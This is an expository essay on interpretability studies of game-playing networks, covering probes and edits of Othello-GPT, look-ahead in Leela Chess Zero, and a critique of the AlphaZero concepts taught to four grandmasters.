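Li and colleagues concluded that the network stores the board in a nonlinear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that this conclusion depended on how the discs were labelled. Linear probes worked almost perfectly on the same network when each disc was labelled "mine" if it belonged to the player to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

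The square E5 shows why. Othello starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black opens on C5, which turns D5 black, and White replies on C4, which turns D4 white. E5 stays black throughout. But the disc there is "yours" after Black's move, when it is White's turn, and "mine" after White's reply, when it is Black's turn again.

Suppose one direction in the activation gives m, which is +1 when E5 is "mine" and −1 when it is "yours". Another direction gives t, which is +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The first two rows of the table follow the game, and the other two show the readings for a white disc on the same square.

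| Disc on E5 | Player to move | m | t | m × t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| White | White | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The disc is black when m and t match and white when they differ. This is the same pattern as in the earlier example of nonlinear storage, so no weighted sum of m and t can give the colour. Multiplying m by t does give the colour, and a nonlinear probe can learn to do something equivalent. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" only needs to read m.

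The measured accuracies fit this explanation well. With colour labels, linear probes reached about 75% and nonlinear probes 98.7%. With "mine" and "yours", linear probes reached 99.6%. The 75% is close to what a probe would score if it recognised every empty square and guessed each disc's colour at random. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so that probe would score roughly 53 + 47/2, or 76%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours", rising from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5%.

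The high score at the first layer suggests that much of the board is easy to guess. For instance, a disc often still belongs to whoever placed it, and working out who that was takes little computation. The later improvement, from about 9% of squares wrong to less than 1%, is more impressive. Nanda and colleagues' untrained baseline is not much use here, because its accuracy of about 35% is lower than the 53% one gets by always answering "empty".

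The new labels also make editing simpler. Adding the "mine" direction for a square to the activation at each layer changes an opponent's disc there into one's own. This left 0.10 errors on average, about as few as the step-by-step method. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02. The network also marks which discs the latest move has turned over. Subtracting that mark from a disc reduced the average error from 1.69 to 0.49, so the mark also influences the predictions.

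Nanda and colleagues think the original labels risked "projecting our preconceptions". People describe Othello boards in black and white, but whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player to move. The earlier work was right that a linear probe for colour fails, but it missed this equally human concept because nobody had thought to label it. The Othello result is a reason to try other labels for the chess concepts that fade in AlphaZero's later blocks before concluding that the network has moved beyond human ideas.

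### Many local rules or one board

The edits show what the network does with its board, but not how it computes it. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04, 2024), an interim report on reverse-engineering the network, raises the main objection to calling this board a model of the game. It presents evidence that Othello-GPT computes the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of it. For example, one rule could mark D4 as flipped if the latest move was on C4 while D4 held an enemy disc and E4 a friendly one. Other squares and directions would need their own rules. jylin04 cannot rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm, but thinks a bag of rules is more likely.

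One reply, from a discussion of *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, is that local rules may be close to the best this kind of network can do. This seems right to me. A person would replay the game move by move, but Othello-GPT can't carry out one step per move because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves.

 

The discussion also suggests studying whether longer training would replace the rules with something more general, as happens in some other small networks.

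The objection is compatible with the editing results, because a network can assemble a board from hundreds of local rules and then depend on that board to choose its moves. The test on unreachable boards does not distinguish between the two accounts either. Whether a move is legal depends only on the lines through one square, so local rules would still work on a board that no game could reach. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven language models trained on Othello learned the board layout and represented it in similar ways. They consider this much stronger evidence that such models learn a model of the game's world. It is stronger evidence that the models represent the board, but it does not show how they compute it.

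A more serious problem for the idea of one central board is that Othello-GPT can sometimes find the legal moves without it. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which the whole board was readable and the earliest at which the legal moves were right. From around move 30, the legal moves were often right at an earlier layer than the board was readable, and this became more common towards the end of the game. Few empty squares remain by then, and many of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet editing the network's internal board still worked after move 30, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit. So the network still uses the board late in the game, but probably alongside other ways of finding the legal moves.

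### Testing use by behaviour in Hex

Othello-GPT only has to predict legal moves, so this evidence concerns the rules of a game. Strategic concepts are harder to test because they rarely determine a move. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) built positions where a concept does determine the move. They studied an AlphaZero-style agent for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board of hexagonal cells. One basic concept in Hex is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one of the cells, the player can connect the pieces by taking the other.

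The team used probes to check whether the network represented nine such concepts, then built 100 test positions for each concept. In the bridge test, the opponent attacks the bridge, and the agent wins if it makes the connecting reply and loses otherwise. By the end of training, the agent could use all the concepts that help to connect pieces. During training, its behaviour began to improve before the probe scores did, and the search improved before the network's own move choices. The network seems to learn the right replies after the search finds them, as one would expect from how AlphaZero learns.

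The agent did worse with dead cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them. Even after training, it wasted moves on such cells in about 25% of the tests, and the concept was also harder to read with probes. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the agent may have no reason to avoid a wasted move that doesn't change the result. So a concept can be correct and useful to people but matter little to a strong program's play.

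Passing a behavioural test is weaker evidence of use than a successful edit, because it shows that the agent can find the move but not that it relies on what the probe detected to do so. In every test of a connecting concept, the opponent is about to complete a winning chain. The team acknowledges that an agent that had only learned to block such chains might pass all of these tests. They also didn't check whether the agent makes mistakes in the positions where the probe fails.

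### A future move in Leela's activations

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) intervened inside Leela Chess Zero's network to test whether it considers future moves even when it runs only once, without search. They used a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. A similar network playing without search has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The version they studied keeps a separate activation of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, so a researcher can change what is stored at one square and leave the other 63 alone.

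In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where a black pawn has to capture it. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The team counts each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook move before choosing the knight move, and the natural square to check for this is h4, where the rook lands.

Many chess positions need no look-ahead, so the choice of positions matters. The team started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and removed every puzzle where a tiny version of Leela gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%. They kept only puzzles where the full network gave each of those moves at least 50%. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious, because otherwise there would be no single third move to find. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%.

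For each puzzle, the team altered the position by adding a pawn, removing one, or moving another piece. The alteration had to cut the full network's probability for the correct move to below 10% while hardly affecting the tiny network. An obvious change, such as a pawn that attacks the destination square, would affect both networks, so this filter favours subtler ones. The team then ran the full network on the original puzzle but replaced the activation of one square at one layer with its activation from the altered position. If the correct move became less likely, the original activation had carried information the network used to choose it.

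They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. At layer 10, replacing the activation at the third move's destination lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among all squares except the altered one and the destinations of the first and third moves. This averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%. The important square changes with depth. In the example, it is the altered square h6 in the early layers, h4 in the middle and g6 near the end, where the network uses it to output the knight move.

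Information must therefore travel from h4 to g6. In a transformer, attention heads copy information between squares according to a table of weights. One head in layer 12 often has its largest weight on this connection, from the third move's destination to the first's. Setting that one weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million such weights in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.

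Other heads follow the movement of particular pieces, such as rooks. In puzzles with longer solutions, Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of that piece's destination square. This should hide what the piece would do after arriving. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other piece types had little effect.

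Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move's destination. The probe scores each candidate square by transforming the activations at that square and at the first move's destination, then multiplying the results. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on an untrained network. The 92% applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clear solution, so it is weak evidence about ordinary positions.

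Together, the experiments are good evidence that Leela uses a representation of a future move in some positions. The evidence is strongest for sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece there. In the other 17%, nearly all the effects are smaller, and the connection in layer 12 matters less than the rest of its attention head, which is the reverse of the main result.

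I also think the tiny network is an imperfect filter for rules of thumb. It has only 390,000 weights, so passing the filter shows only that a pattern is too complicated for a very small network. The full network could in principle have learned many mating patterns, including one that links a knight on g6 to a rook on h4. The flow of information between the two squares counts against a simple lookup, but there is no sharp line between a complicated pattern and a short calculation. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela compares several lines of play, which would be closer to what people mean by search.

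### Tracing a whole decision

Jenner and colleagues knew which squares to examine because they had a specific hypothesis. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to follow a decision through the entire network without such a hypothesis. They use a newer Leela network, BT4, which solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles without search.

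Each layer of this network has two parts. The attention module moves information between squares, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each square separately. For every part, Lin and colleagues train a sparse replacement that imitates its output using a few features at a time. The replacement for an MLP, called a transcoder, computes

f = TopK(Wx + a), ŷ = Df + d

where x is the MLP's input and ŷ is the estimate of its output. TopK keeps the 30 largest feature strengths and sets the others to zero. This is close to a sparse autoencoder, except that an autoencoder rebuilds the activation it receives, while a transcoder predicts what the MLP will do with it.

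The replacement for an attention module uses many very small attention heads. Each reads a single number v from every square and adds these numbers up for square i:

fᵢ = Aᵢ₁v₁ + Aᵢ₂v₂ + … + Aᵢ₆₄v₆₄

The weights A determine how much each square contributes, so one can see which squares produced a feature. Each replacement has 16,384 features, 30 of which are active on any given square.

The replacements are far from exact. Their explained variance, which is calculated like the r² of a probe, is above 0.6 for every module, and the average size of the error is below 30% of the average size of the output. The worst replacements, those for attention modules in the middle layers, miss a substantial part of the variation. These figures describe each module separately. The paper doesn't report how much of the whole network's computation the features explain together, or how well the network would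 play with every module replaced.

The features are much easier to understand than single neurons. Three chess players rated how consistently each feature or neuron responded to the same thing, from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and MLP neurons 2.05. The team also wrote rules to check some of the labels. A feature labelled "opponent's knight" matched its rule perfectly, but the labels for tactical features are often only approximate. For one labelled as a checkmate threat by the opponent's queen, 67% of its activations fit the rule, and it responded to only 10% of the cases the rule covers.

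To trace a move, Lin and colleagues remove each active feature in turn and record how the move's probability changes. They keep the most influential features, 200 in their main example, and link two if removing the earlier one changes the later one enough. These interventions act on the original network, so errors in the replacements don't distort the measured effects on its moves. But the trace can't include anything the replacements fail to capture.

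The main example is a position in which the network makes a rare mistake. White's queen, supported by a bishop on d3, can give checkmate by capturing on h7. The network gives this move a probability of 28.8%, but gives 35.8% to a pawn capture on g7. The table shows how several interventions affected the probability of the checkmating move.

| Intervention | Probability of the checkmating move |
|---|---|
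| None | 28.8% |
| Cut the link from d3 to h7 in three "bishop movement" features | 23.4% |
| Subtract twice the contribution of those three features | 0.7% |
| Copy the feature "defended by the opponent's rook" to h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove the feature "own pawn" on g2 | 90.6% |
| Take the pawn on g2 off the board | 91.7% |

The result for the rook feature is persuasive, because capturing on h7 would be a worse move if a rook defended that square. The evidence about the bishop is weaker than the fall to 0.7% suggests. Subtracting a contribution once removes it, and subtracting it twice pushes the activation in the opposite direction. Lin and colleagues justify the stronger intervention by arguing that similar features in several layers can replace one another. That may be true, but cutting the link lowered the probability by only about five points.

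The g2 pawn clearly causes the network's hesitation, since removing its feature has almost the same effect as removing the pawn itself. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the network overvaluing defence. In their account, the pawn makes White's position look secure, so the network favours a cautious move over an immediate win. In tests of this explanation, suppressing a feature related to the queen's protection raised the probability of checkmate by 3.6 percentage points, and copying a feature for rook threats to g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture by 3.2 points. Both effects are far too small to explain the jump from 28.8% to 90.6%, so the explanation is still a guess.

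Over a larger set of positions, the team compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's two highest-scoring moves. The overlap, measured as shared features divided by all features in either set, averaged 7%, or about 13 shared features out of 100. It was under 2% when the network scored one move far above the other. The team interpreted the low overlap as parallel reasoning about different moves. Some separation would be expected anyway, because the network calculates each move's score from the activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it reaches.

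The method also traces how the network processes the puzzle with the knight on g6 and the rook on h4. Features for the rook's attack appear on h4, and later features carry information from there to g6. This supports Jenner and colleagues' finding, using a different method and a different Leela network. Every feature that Lin and colleagues name, such as bishop movement or a threat of checkmate, is ordinary chess knowledge, though they argue that features found without labels could reveal reasoning that differs from human intuition. They also report features that they could not interpret.

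### What an intervention leaves open

A successful intervention shows that a direction affects the model's moves, but its name can still be wrong. In Othello this is a small risk, because "this disc is now mine" implies an exact list of legal moves, so a wrong name would soon lead to wrong predictions. In chess, a feature's name usually implies only that some move should become more or less likely, which many other names would also imply. The bishop features might just as well represent pressure on the squares around the king, and cutting the link from d3 to h7 would not show which interpretation is right.

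An intervention also doesn't show how often a concept determines the output. A network can represent the right continuation and still choose another move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* states in its subtitle that learned priors override look-ahead in a chess-playing network. The missed checkmate looks similar, since the network had features for the winning attack but preferred the pawn capture. To measure how much look-ahead contributes to Leela's play in general, researchers would have to intervene on ordinary positions as well as selected puzzles.

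The biggest limitation is that each of the convincing experiments depended on someone knowing what the concept implies. Li and colleagues could list the legal moves on the edited board, and Jenner and colleagues knew the solution to the puzzle. If a direction represents a concept that nobody has, researchers may find that the network plays worse when they erase it, but they can't predict which moves should change or why.

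## AlphaZero and the concepts taught to four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues used teaching instead of erasure to test directions whose meaning nobody knows. They searched AlphaZero's activations for directions, used each one to collect chess positions, and checked whether a student who had studied some of those positions did better on the others. The students were earlier versions of AlphaZero and then grandmasters. Neither test required anyone to say what the concept was.

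People noticed move 37, the usual example of machine-unique knowledge, only because AlphaGo played it in a public match in front of experts. Schut and colleagues wanted a more systematic way to find such knowledge, since relying on experts to be surprised will miss ideas that never produce a startling move. They chose chess because its long recorded history gives a reasonable estimate of what people know, and because ratings measure how well someone plays.

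### Comparing the chosen line with worse ones

AlphaZero searches a tree of possible continuations and rates one of them best. Schut and colleagues assume that a plan has a reason behind it, and that this reason appears as a difference between the network's activations along the best continuation and those along a worse one.

Let z⁺(1), z⁺(2), …, z⁺(T) be the activations at one layer for the first T positions of the best line, and z⁻(1), z⁻(2), …, z⁻(T) those for a worse line. The concept vector v is the solution to this problem:

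minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

subject to v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) for every t from 1 to T

The inequalities require each position in the best line to lie at least as far along v as the matching position in the worse line. The sum of absolute values is the L1 penalty again, which the team uses to exclude anything irrelevant to the concept.

This version suits plans that increase something, such as the activity of one's pieces. Plans that avoid something, such as the loss of a piece, use the reverse inequality. When two lines are about equally good, AlphaZero's choice between them may be arbitrary, so the team ignored pairs with similar value estimates and similar visit counts (how often the search explored each line). A longer early version of the study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023), gives the thresholds as 0.20 for the value and 10% for the visits.

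A small example shows how the optimisation works. Suppose an activation has only two entries and T is 2. Subtracting the worse line's activation from the best line's gives (2, −1) for the first position and (1, 0.5) for the second. If v has to score the best line higher by a margin of at least 1 each time, the conditions are:

2v₁ − v₂ ≥ 1

v₁ + 0.5v₂ ≥ 1

The solution is v = (1, 0), which scores the best line higher by 2 in the first position and by 1 in the second. Nothing smaller works, because a unit of v₂ contributes half as much as a unit of v₁ in the second condition. The first entry is higher along the best line in both positions, while the second is higher in one position and lower in the other, so the first is the better candidate for the reason behind the plan.

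The published formula omits the margin of 1 and only requires the best line to score at least as high as the worse one. The vector (0, 0) meets that requirement because it gives both lines a score of zero, and no vector has a smaller sum of absolute values. Read literally, the published problem always has zero as its solution. The preprint used cvxpy, a standard software package, to solve the problem, but it doesn't state a margin or any rule that fixes the length of v.

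The vectors the team used can't have been zero, because a zero vector would fit every chess position and so could not pick any out. The code presumably contained an extra condition that ruled out zero. If that condition was a margin, its size makes little difference, since doubling it only doubles v, but other conditions could give different vectors. Anyone who wants to repeat the search has to guess which condition the team used, and the team could not share AlphaZero's code or games because they are proprietary.

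To narrow down the possible vectors, the team compared the best line with several worse ones that diverged from it at the first move or a few moves later. The team also restricted the search to positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, so it should score about 61% against the weaker one. AlphaZero learned whatever separates these versions late in training, so it is less likely to be elementary.

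### Why a fitted vector proves little

A vector that meets the conditions can almost always be found, whether or not the plan rests on a reusable idea, because the vector has far more entries than there are conditions. The preprint gives T as 5 or 10, and with T = 10 and a handful of worse lines, there are at most about 60 inequalities for a vector of 16,384 entries. Schut and colleagues accept that many of their vectors represent known concepts or apply to only one position.

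The team then looks for other positions that the same vector fits. For each candidate position, they run AlphaZero's search, take the best line and a worse one, and check whether the best line scores higher on v at every step. Positions that pass are the concept's prototypes. In one published prototype, most players would attack Black's king by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept as dynamic manoeuvres that span the board.

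Some prototypes will fit by chance. With T = 5, a meaningless vector that satisfies each comparison half the time, independently of the others, would pass all five in 1 position out of 32, so a search through 10,000 positions would find about 300 "prototypes" with nothing in common. Successive positions in a line are similar, which would make accidental matches even more frequent. A set of prototypes therefore doesn't show that a concept exists, and the evidence has to come from the filters that follow.

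### Teaching an earlier AlphaZero

The first filter is teachability. If the prototypes share a useful concept, a student who trains on some of them should improve on the rest.

The student has to understand chess without already knowing the concept. Schut and colleagues therefore took, for each concept, the latest training checkpoint whose favourite move matched the finished AlphaZero's on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They split the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set, and adjusted the student's weights to bring its move probabilities closer to the teacher's. The quantity they minimised is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over the training positions:

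Σ p(move) × ln(p(move) / q(move))

Here p is the teacher's probability for a move and q is the student's. If the teacher gives two moves 90% and 10% while the student gives them 50% each, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. It is zero when the two assign the same probabilities.

As a control, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games that also contained meaningful plans. The control was needed because the teacher is much stronger than the student, so almost any lesson should help somewhat. In the published examples, the students taught with prototypes improved far more on unseen prototypes than the control students did. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

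This is good evidence that students can learn something from the prototypes. It is less clear that they learn a specific concept, because students taught with prototypes also improved more on random positions than the control students, who had practised on random positions. So the prototypes seem to be better teaching material in general, perhaps because choosing the right plan matters more in them. A further control could train students on the prototypes of one concept and test them on those of another. If they did nearly as well as students tested on the concept they had trained on, the boundaries between the concepts would mean little.

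The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors. Schut and colleagues attribute this to the 20% rule for choosing students, so the filter apparently removed most vectors before any teaching, because they had no suitable student.

Teachability also doesn't show that AlphaZero uses the direction v when it chooses a move. The vector separates good lines from bad ones, but so would any vector correlated with the real reason. In her doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (Schut, 2025), Schut treats verifying that a concept influences the model's behaviour as a separate stage, after locating the concept and before translating it for people. In the preprint, the team ran a test of this kind by amplifying concepts in the activations. However, the main evidence for the new concepts is that pupils learned from the prototypes, which they could do even if AlphaZero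 used some other direction to choose its moves.

### New to people, as far as games can show

The second filter is novelty. Schut and colleagues first asked whether AlphaZero's games contain anything that human games don't. They took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games, ran AlphaZero's network on all of them, and calculated the rank of each set of activations. The rank is the number of independent directions needed to build every activation in the set. For example, the activations (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) lie along one direction, so the set has rank 1. Adding (1, 0) would raise the rank to 2.

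| | Board input | Layer 19 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters' games | 730 | 7,857 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 6,771 |
| Largest possible rank | 7,616 | 16,384 | 16,384 |

Layer 19 is the last layer of the main part of the network, and layer 23 is in the part that produces the move probabilities. AlphaZero's games have a higher rank than the grandmasters' games in both, by about 5% at layer 19 and 3% at layer 23. The team therefore looked for new concepts in these two layers. The difference doesn't seem to come from more varied boards, because the grandmasters' games have a marginally higher rank at the input.

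But the ranks are weak evidence of superhuman knowledge. Both sets of games are compared using AlphaZero's own network, so the 7,857 directions describe how AlphaZero encodes positions that grandmasters reached, not what the grandmasters understood.

The two ranks also don't measure how much the sets of activations overlap. Two sets can have the same rank and share no direction, so the grandmasters' games might well contain directions that AlphaZero's lack. Rank also counts every direction in which the activations vary equally, however small the variation. The 5% gap is hard to interpret without knowing how much the ranks of two separate samples of grandmaster games differ. The control at the input is also fairly crude, because two collections of games can have almost equal input ranks and still contain very different kinds of position.

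The filter itself uses a more specific measure. From each set of activations, Schut and colleagues derive a list of basis vectors (perpendicular directions of length one, from which one can rebuild the activations). They then try to rebuild the concept vector v from the first k basis vectors of each list. The novelty score is

(error with the human basis) − (error with AlphaZero's basis)

Suppose v is (0, 1), the first human basis vector is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0.6, 0.8). The human vector is orthogonal to v, so the squared error is 1. The best multiple of AlphaZero's vector is 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.48, 0.64), which leaves a squared error of 0.48² + 0.36² = 0.36. The novelty score for k = 1 is therefore 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. The team kept a concept only if the score was positive for every k they tried.

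The second filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first. Of every 1,000 candidate vectors, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The novelty filter is the more lenient of the two, and it is biased towards passing vectors. The team fitted each vector to positions from AlphaZero's games, so a basis taken from those games has an advantage in reconstructing it, even if people already know the concept. Running the same search on grandmasters' games would show how large this advantage is. If many vectors from human games also passed as novel, the filter would be of little use. A positive score means that a vector fits AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games, but it doesn't show that people lack the concept.

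### Thirteen concepts and four players

All four grandmasters hold or have held a world championship title of some kind, and they rank in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players. Schut and colleagues wanted players of this level because they expected the new concepts to lie just beyond human knowledge, where only the best players could learn them from examples. The published article doesn't attach names to the results, but the chess blogger jk_182 identifies the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave in the Lichess post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*.

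The study had three phases. In the first, each grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's solutions, including some of the variations it had calculated. In the third, they tried four new puzzles for each concept. The team assigned the puzzles to the first or third phase at random and never told the players which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were.

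According to the preprint, the players worked at home and had two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third. A player with twelve puzzles therefore had ten minutes for each puzzle and five minutes to study each solution. The players also wrote down their reasoning, and the right move for the wrong reason counted as a mistake. This reduces the effect of lucky guesses, but somebody has to judge the reasoning, and a few such judgements could affect the results of a study this small.

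| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. (The article gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which would be right for 7 out of 16, but for 7 out of 15 it is 9 points.) Each player was taught different concepts, 13 in total. Scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

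The players liked the puzzles. Their comments included "clever", "something new" and "not natural". After seeing a solution, one player called it a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

### A queen for a pawn on h6

One puzzle, set at White's ninth move, shows what the grandmasters had to find. The grandmaster who tried it put a bishop on e3, a sensible move that brings a piece into play and helps control the centre. AlphaZero instead puts the bishop on g5. Black then attacks it by moving a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3.

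The bishop is now where the grandmaster wanted it, and it is Black's turn. The position is the same as it would have been after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7. White has in effect given Black a free move, believing that the move hurts Black.

In the variation Schut and colleagues give, the pawn is worth a queen, though the table lists a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3 and a queen as 9.

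| Moves | What happens | White's balance |
|---|---|---|
| 9.Bg5 h6 10.Be3 O-O | Black pushes the pawn, the bishop retreats, and Black castles | 0 |
| 11.Nxd4 exd4 | The players exchange knights | 0 |
| 12.Qxd4 | White's queen takes a pawn | +1 |
| 12...Ng4 | Black's knight steps aside, so the bishop behind it attacks the queen | +1 |
| 13.hxg4 | White takes the knight and leaves the queen where it is | +4 |
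| 13...Bxd4 | Black's bishop takes the queen | −5 |
| 14.Bxd4 | White's bishop takes that bishop | −2 |

White is better at the end of this line despite being two points behind, though a player who goes by the piece values would reject it. Schut and colleagues explain that Black's pawn on h6 leaves the king vulnerable, and that White would be losing if the pawn were on h7. This is probably because the castled king protects a pawn on h7 but can't reach one on h6, and the bishop that could have guarded h6 from g7 has just left the board. White's capture on g4 also moved White's own pawn off the h-file, so a rook can use that file.

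Black doesn't have to go into this line, but as jk_182 points out, the pawn on h6 also helps White in quieter play. After the grandmaster's move, Black can exchange a pair of knights and then advance the f-pawn, reaching a good position. That advance is weaker once the pawn is on h6, so a player could choose the bishop's detour without having seen the queen sacrifice.

The player who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4. Schut and colleagues take this as a sign that people can learn the concept. This is very little evidence for a single concept, because someone who can solve a quarter of such puzzles and learns nothing will still get at least two of four right about 26% of the time.

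### Did the grandmasters learn the concepts?

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. The average is right, since 11 more puzzles over 13 concepts is 0.85, but the standard error looks much too small for the published counts.

The gain on each concept is a whole number of puzzles. Eight gains are positive, three are zero and two are negative, and they add up to 11. The set of whole numbers with the least spread that fits this description has five gains of 2, three gains of 1, three zeros and two losses of 1. Its standard deviation is 1.14, so the standard error across the 13 concepts is at least 1.14 divided by the square root of 13, or 0.32. The preprint's appendix does not explain the figure of 0.12. It is close to the square of 0.35, so the team may have reported a squared standard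 error by mistake, but that is a guess.

With a standard error of 0.32, the average gain is 2.7 standard errors above zero, compared with 7 using the published figure. That would still be significant at the usual 5% level (p is about 0.02 on a t-test). A cruder test counts only whether scores rose or fell. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur 11% of the time. Neither test accounts for each player contributing three or four of the concepts. The scores probably did go up for some reason other than luck, but the evidence is much weaker than it appears from the published numbers.

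Even if the grandmasters' improvement were certain, its cause would be unclear. The AI students had a control group that trained on random positions, but no grandmasters studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and then took the same test. This is the study's biggest weakness, because the grandmasters had an obvious way to improve without learning any of the concepts. All the puzzles came from positions where a slightly weaker AlphaZero preferred a different move, and many of the solutions are quiet moves that look unnatural. After an hour with a dozen such solutions, a grandmaster might simply start to distrust the natural move.

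Schut and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and call it priming. They reply that players this strong routinely look for moves that aren't obvious, and so should be harder to prime than weaker players. This is partly convincing, but looking for surprising moves in general is different from knowing that a particular puzzle probably has a surprising answer. Priming also had plenty of room to improve on the first-phase scores, since one player solved none of the twelve puzzles.

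The team also mentions that the puzzles vary in difficulty. This is a smaller worry than priming, because random assignment prevents difficulty from systematically favouring one phase, and a correct standard error accounts for the remaining chance differences.

The preprint discusses one puzzle that turned out to be poor. Each phase had four puzzles per concept, so a single bad puzzle can determine whether a concept counts as learned.

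The differences between the players are also hard to interpret. The player with the lowest first score gained the most, and the player with the highest gained the least. Luck would produce the same pattern, because a player who was unlucky the first time will tend to do better the second time, so the player who gained the most did not necessarily learn the most. Kramnik may also have had a head start, because he had worked on the earlier study of AlphaZero's chess knowledge and knew its play better than most grandmasters do.

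The study counted a grandmaster's solution as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. This is usually a good standard, because AlphaZero is much stronger than any grandmaster. But the study measured agreement with AlphaZero, not whether the grandmasters won more games afterwards or remembered the ideas a month later.

The experiment could be improved without many more grandmasters. Each player could attempt puzzles for six concepts in the first and third phases but see AlphaZero's solutions for only three, with a different three for each player. Priming should raise scores on all six concepts, whereas learning should raise them only on the three the player studied.

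Schut and colleagues describe the human study as preliminary in the abstract on the Oxford group's page, and in the article they present it as a proof of concept that needs a larger follow-up. They have published the puzzles, so others could run such a follow-up without access to AlphaZero. They have not released the individual answers, to protect privacy, so nobody outside the team can recalculate the standard error.

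### Concepts that resist description

A second published puzzle illustrates the concept behind the queen sacrifice. White moves the queen to d2, which protects a pawn and prepares to push the b-pawn several moves later. The push gives up a pawn and exposes White's king, which stands behind the b-pawn, but it opens the position at a bad moment for Black. In both puzzles, White makes a quiet move that prepares an unusual sacrifice. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical motifs and the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of White's pieces.

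That description would fit a large share of good chess plans. The team acknowledges that their explanations may not fully capture the concepts, and that what the two puzzles have in common may be unclear. Their method produces a vector and a set of positions, and any description in words comes from people who look at the positions afterwards.

To help interpret the new concepts, the researchers built a graph that links them to human ones, based on how strongly the concepts are related and how often they occur together. This concept has a positive link to White's space advantage, which fits plans that gain space, and positive links in both directions with recapturing pieces. The links show which familiar ideas the concept is related to, but a player can't tell from them when to move a bishop to g5.

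In the discussion under *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, several chess players had trouble finding a common theme in the two puzzles. One of them, CheckRaiseMate, could not find one even after seeing the solutions and the graph, and asked whether something nobody can articulate is a concept at all or just a random mixture of information in AlphaZero's weights. Another reader replied that strong players often act on ideas they can't put into words. A concept doesn't need a name to be real, but the usual evidence for a nameless one is that people who have it reliably do better than people who don't. The grandmaster study is too small and too loosely controlled to provide this evidence.

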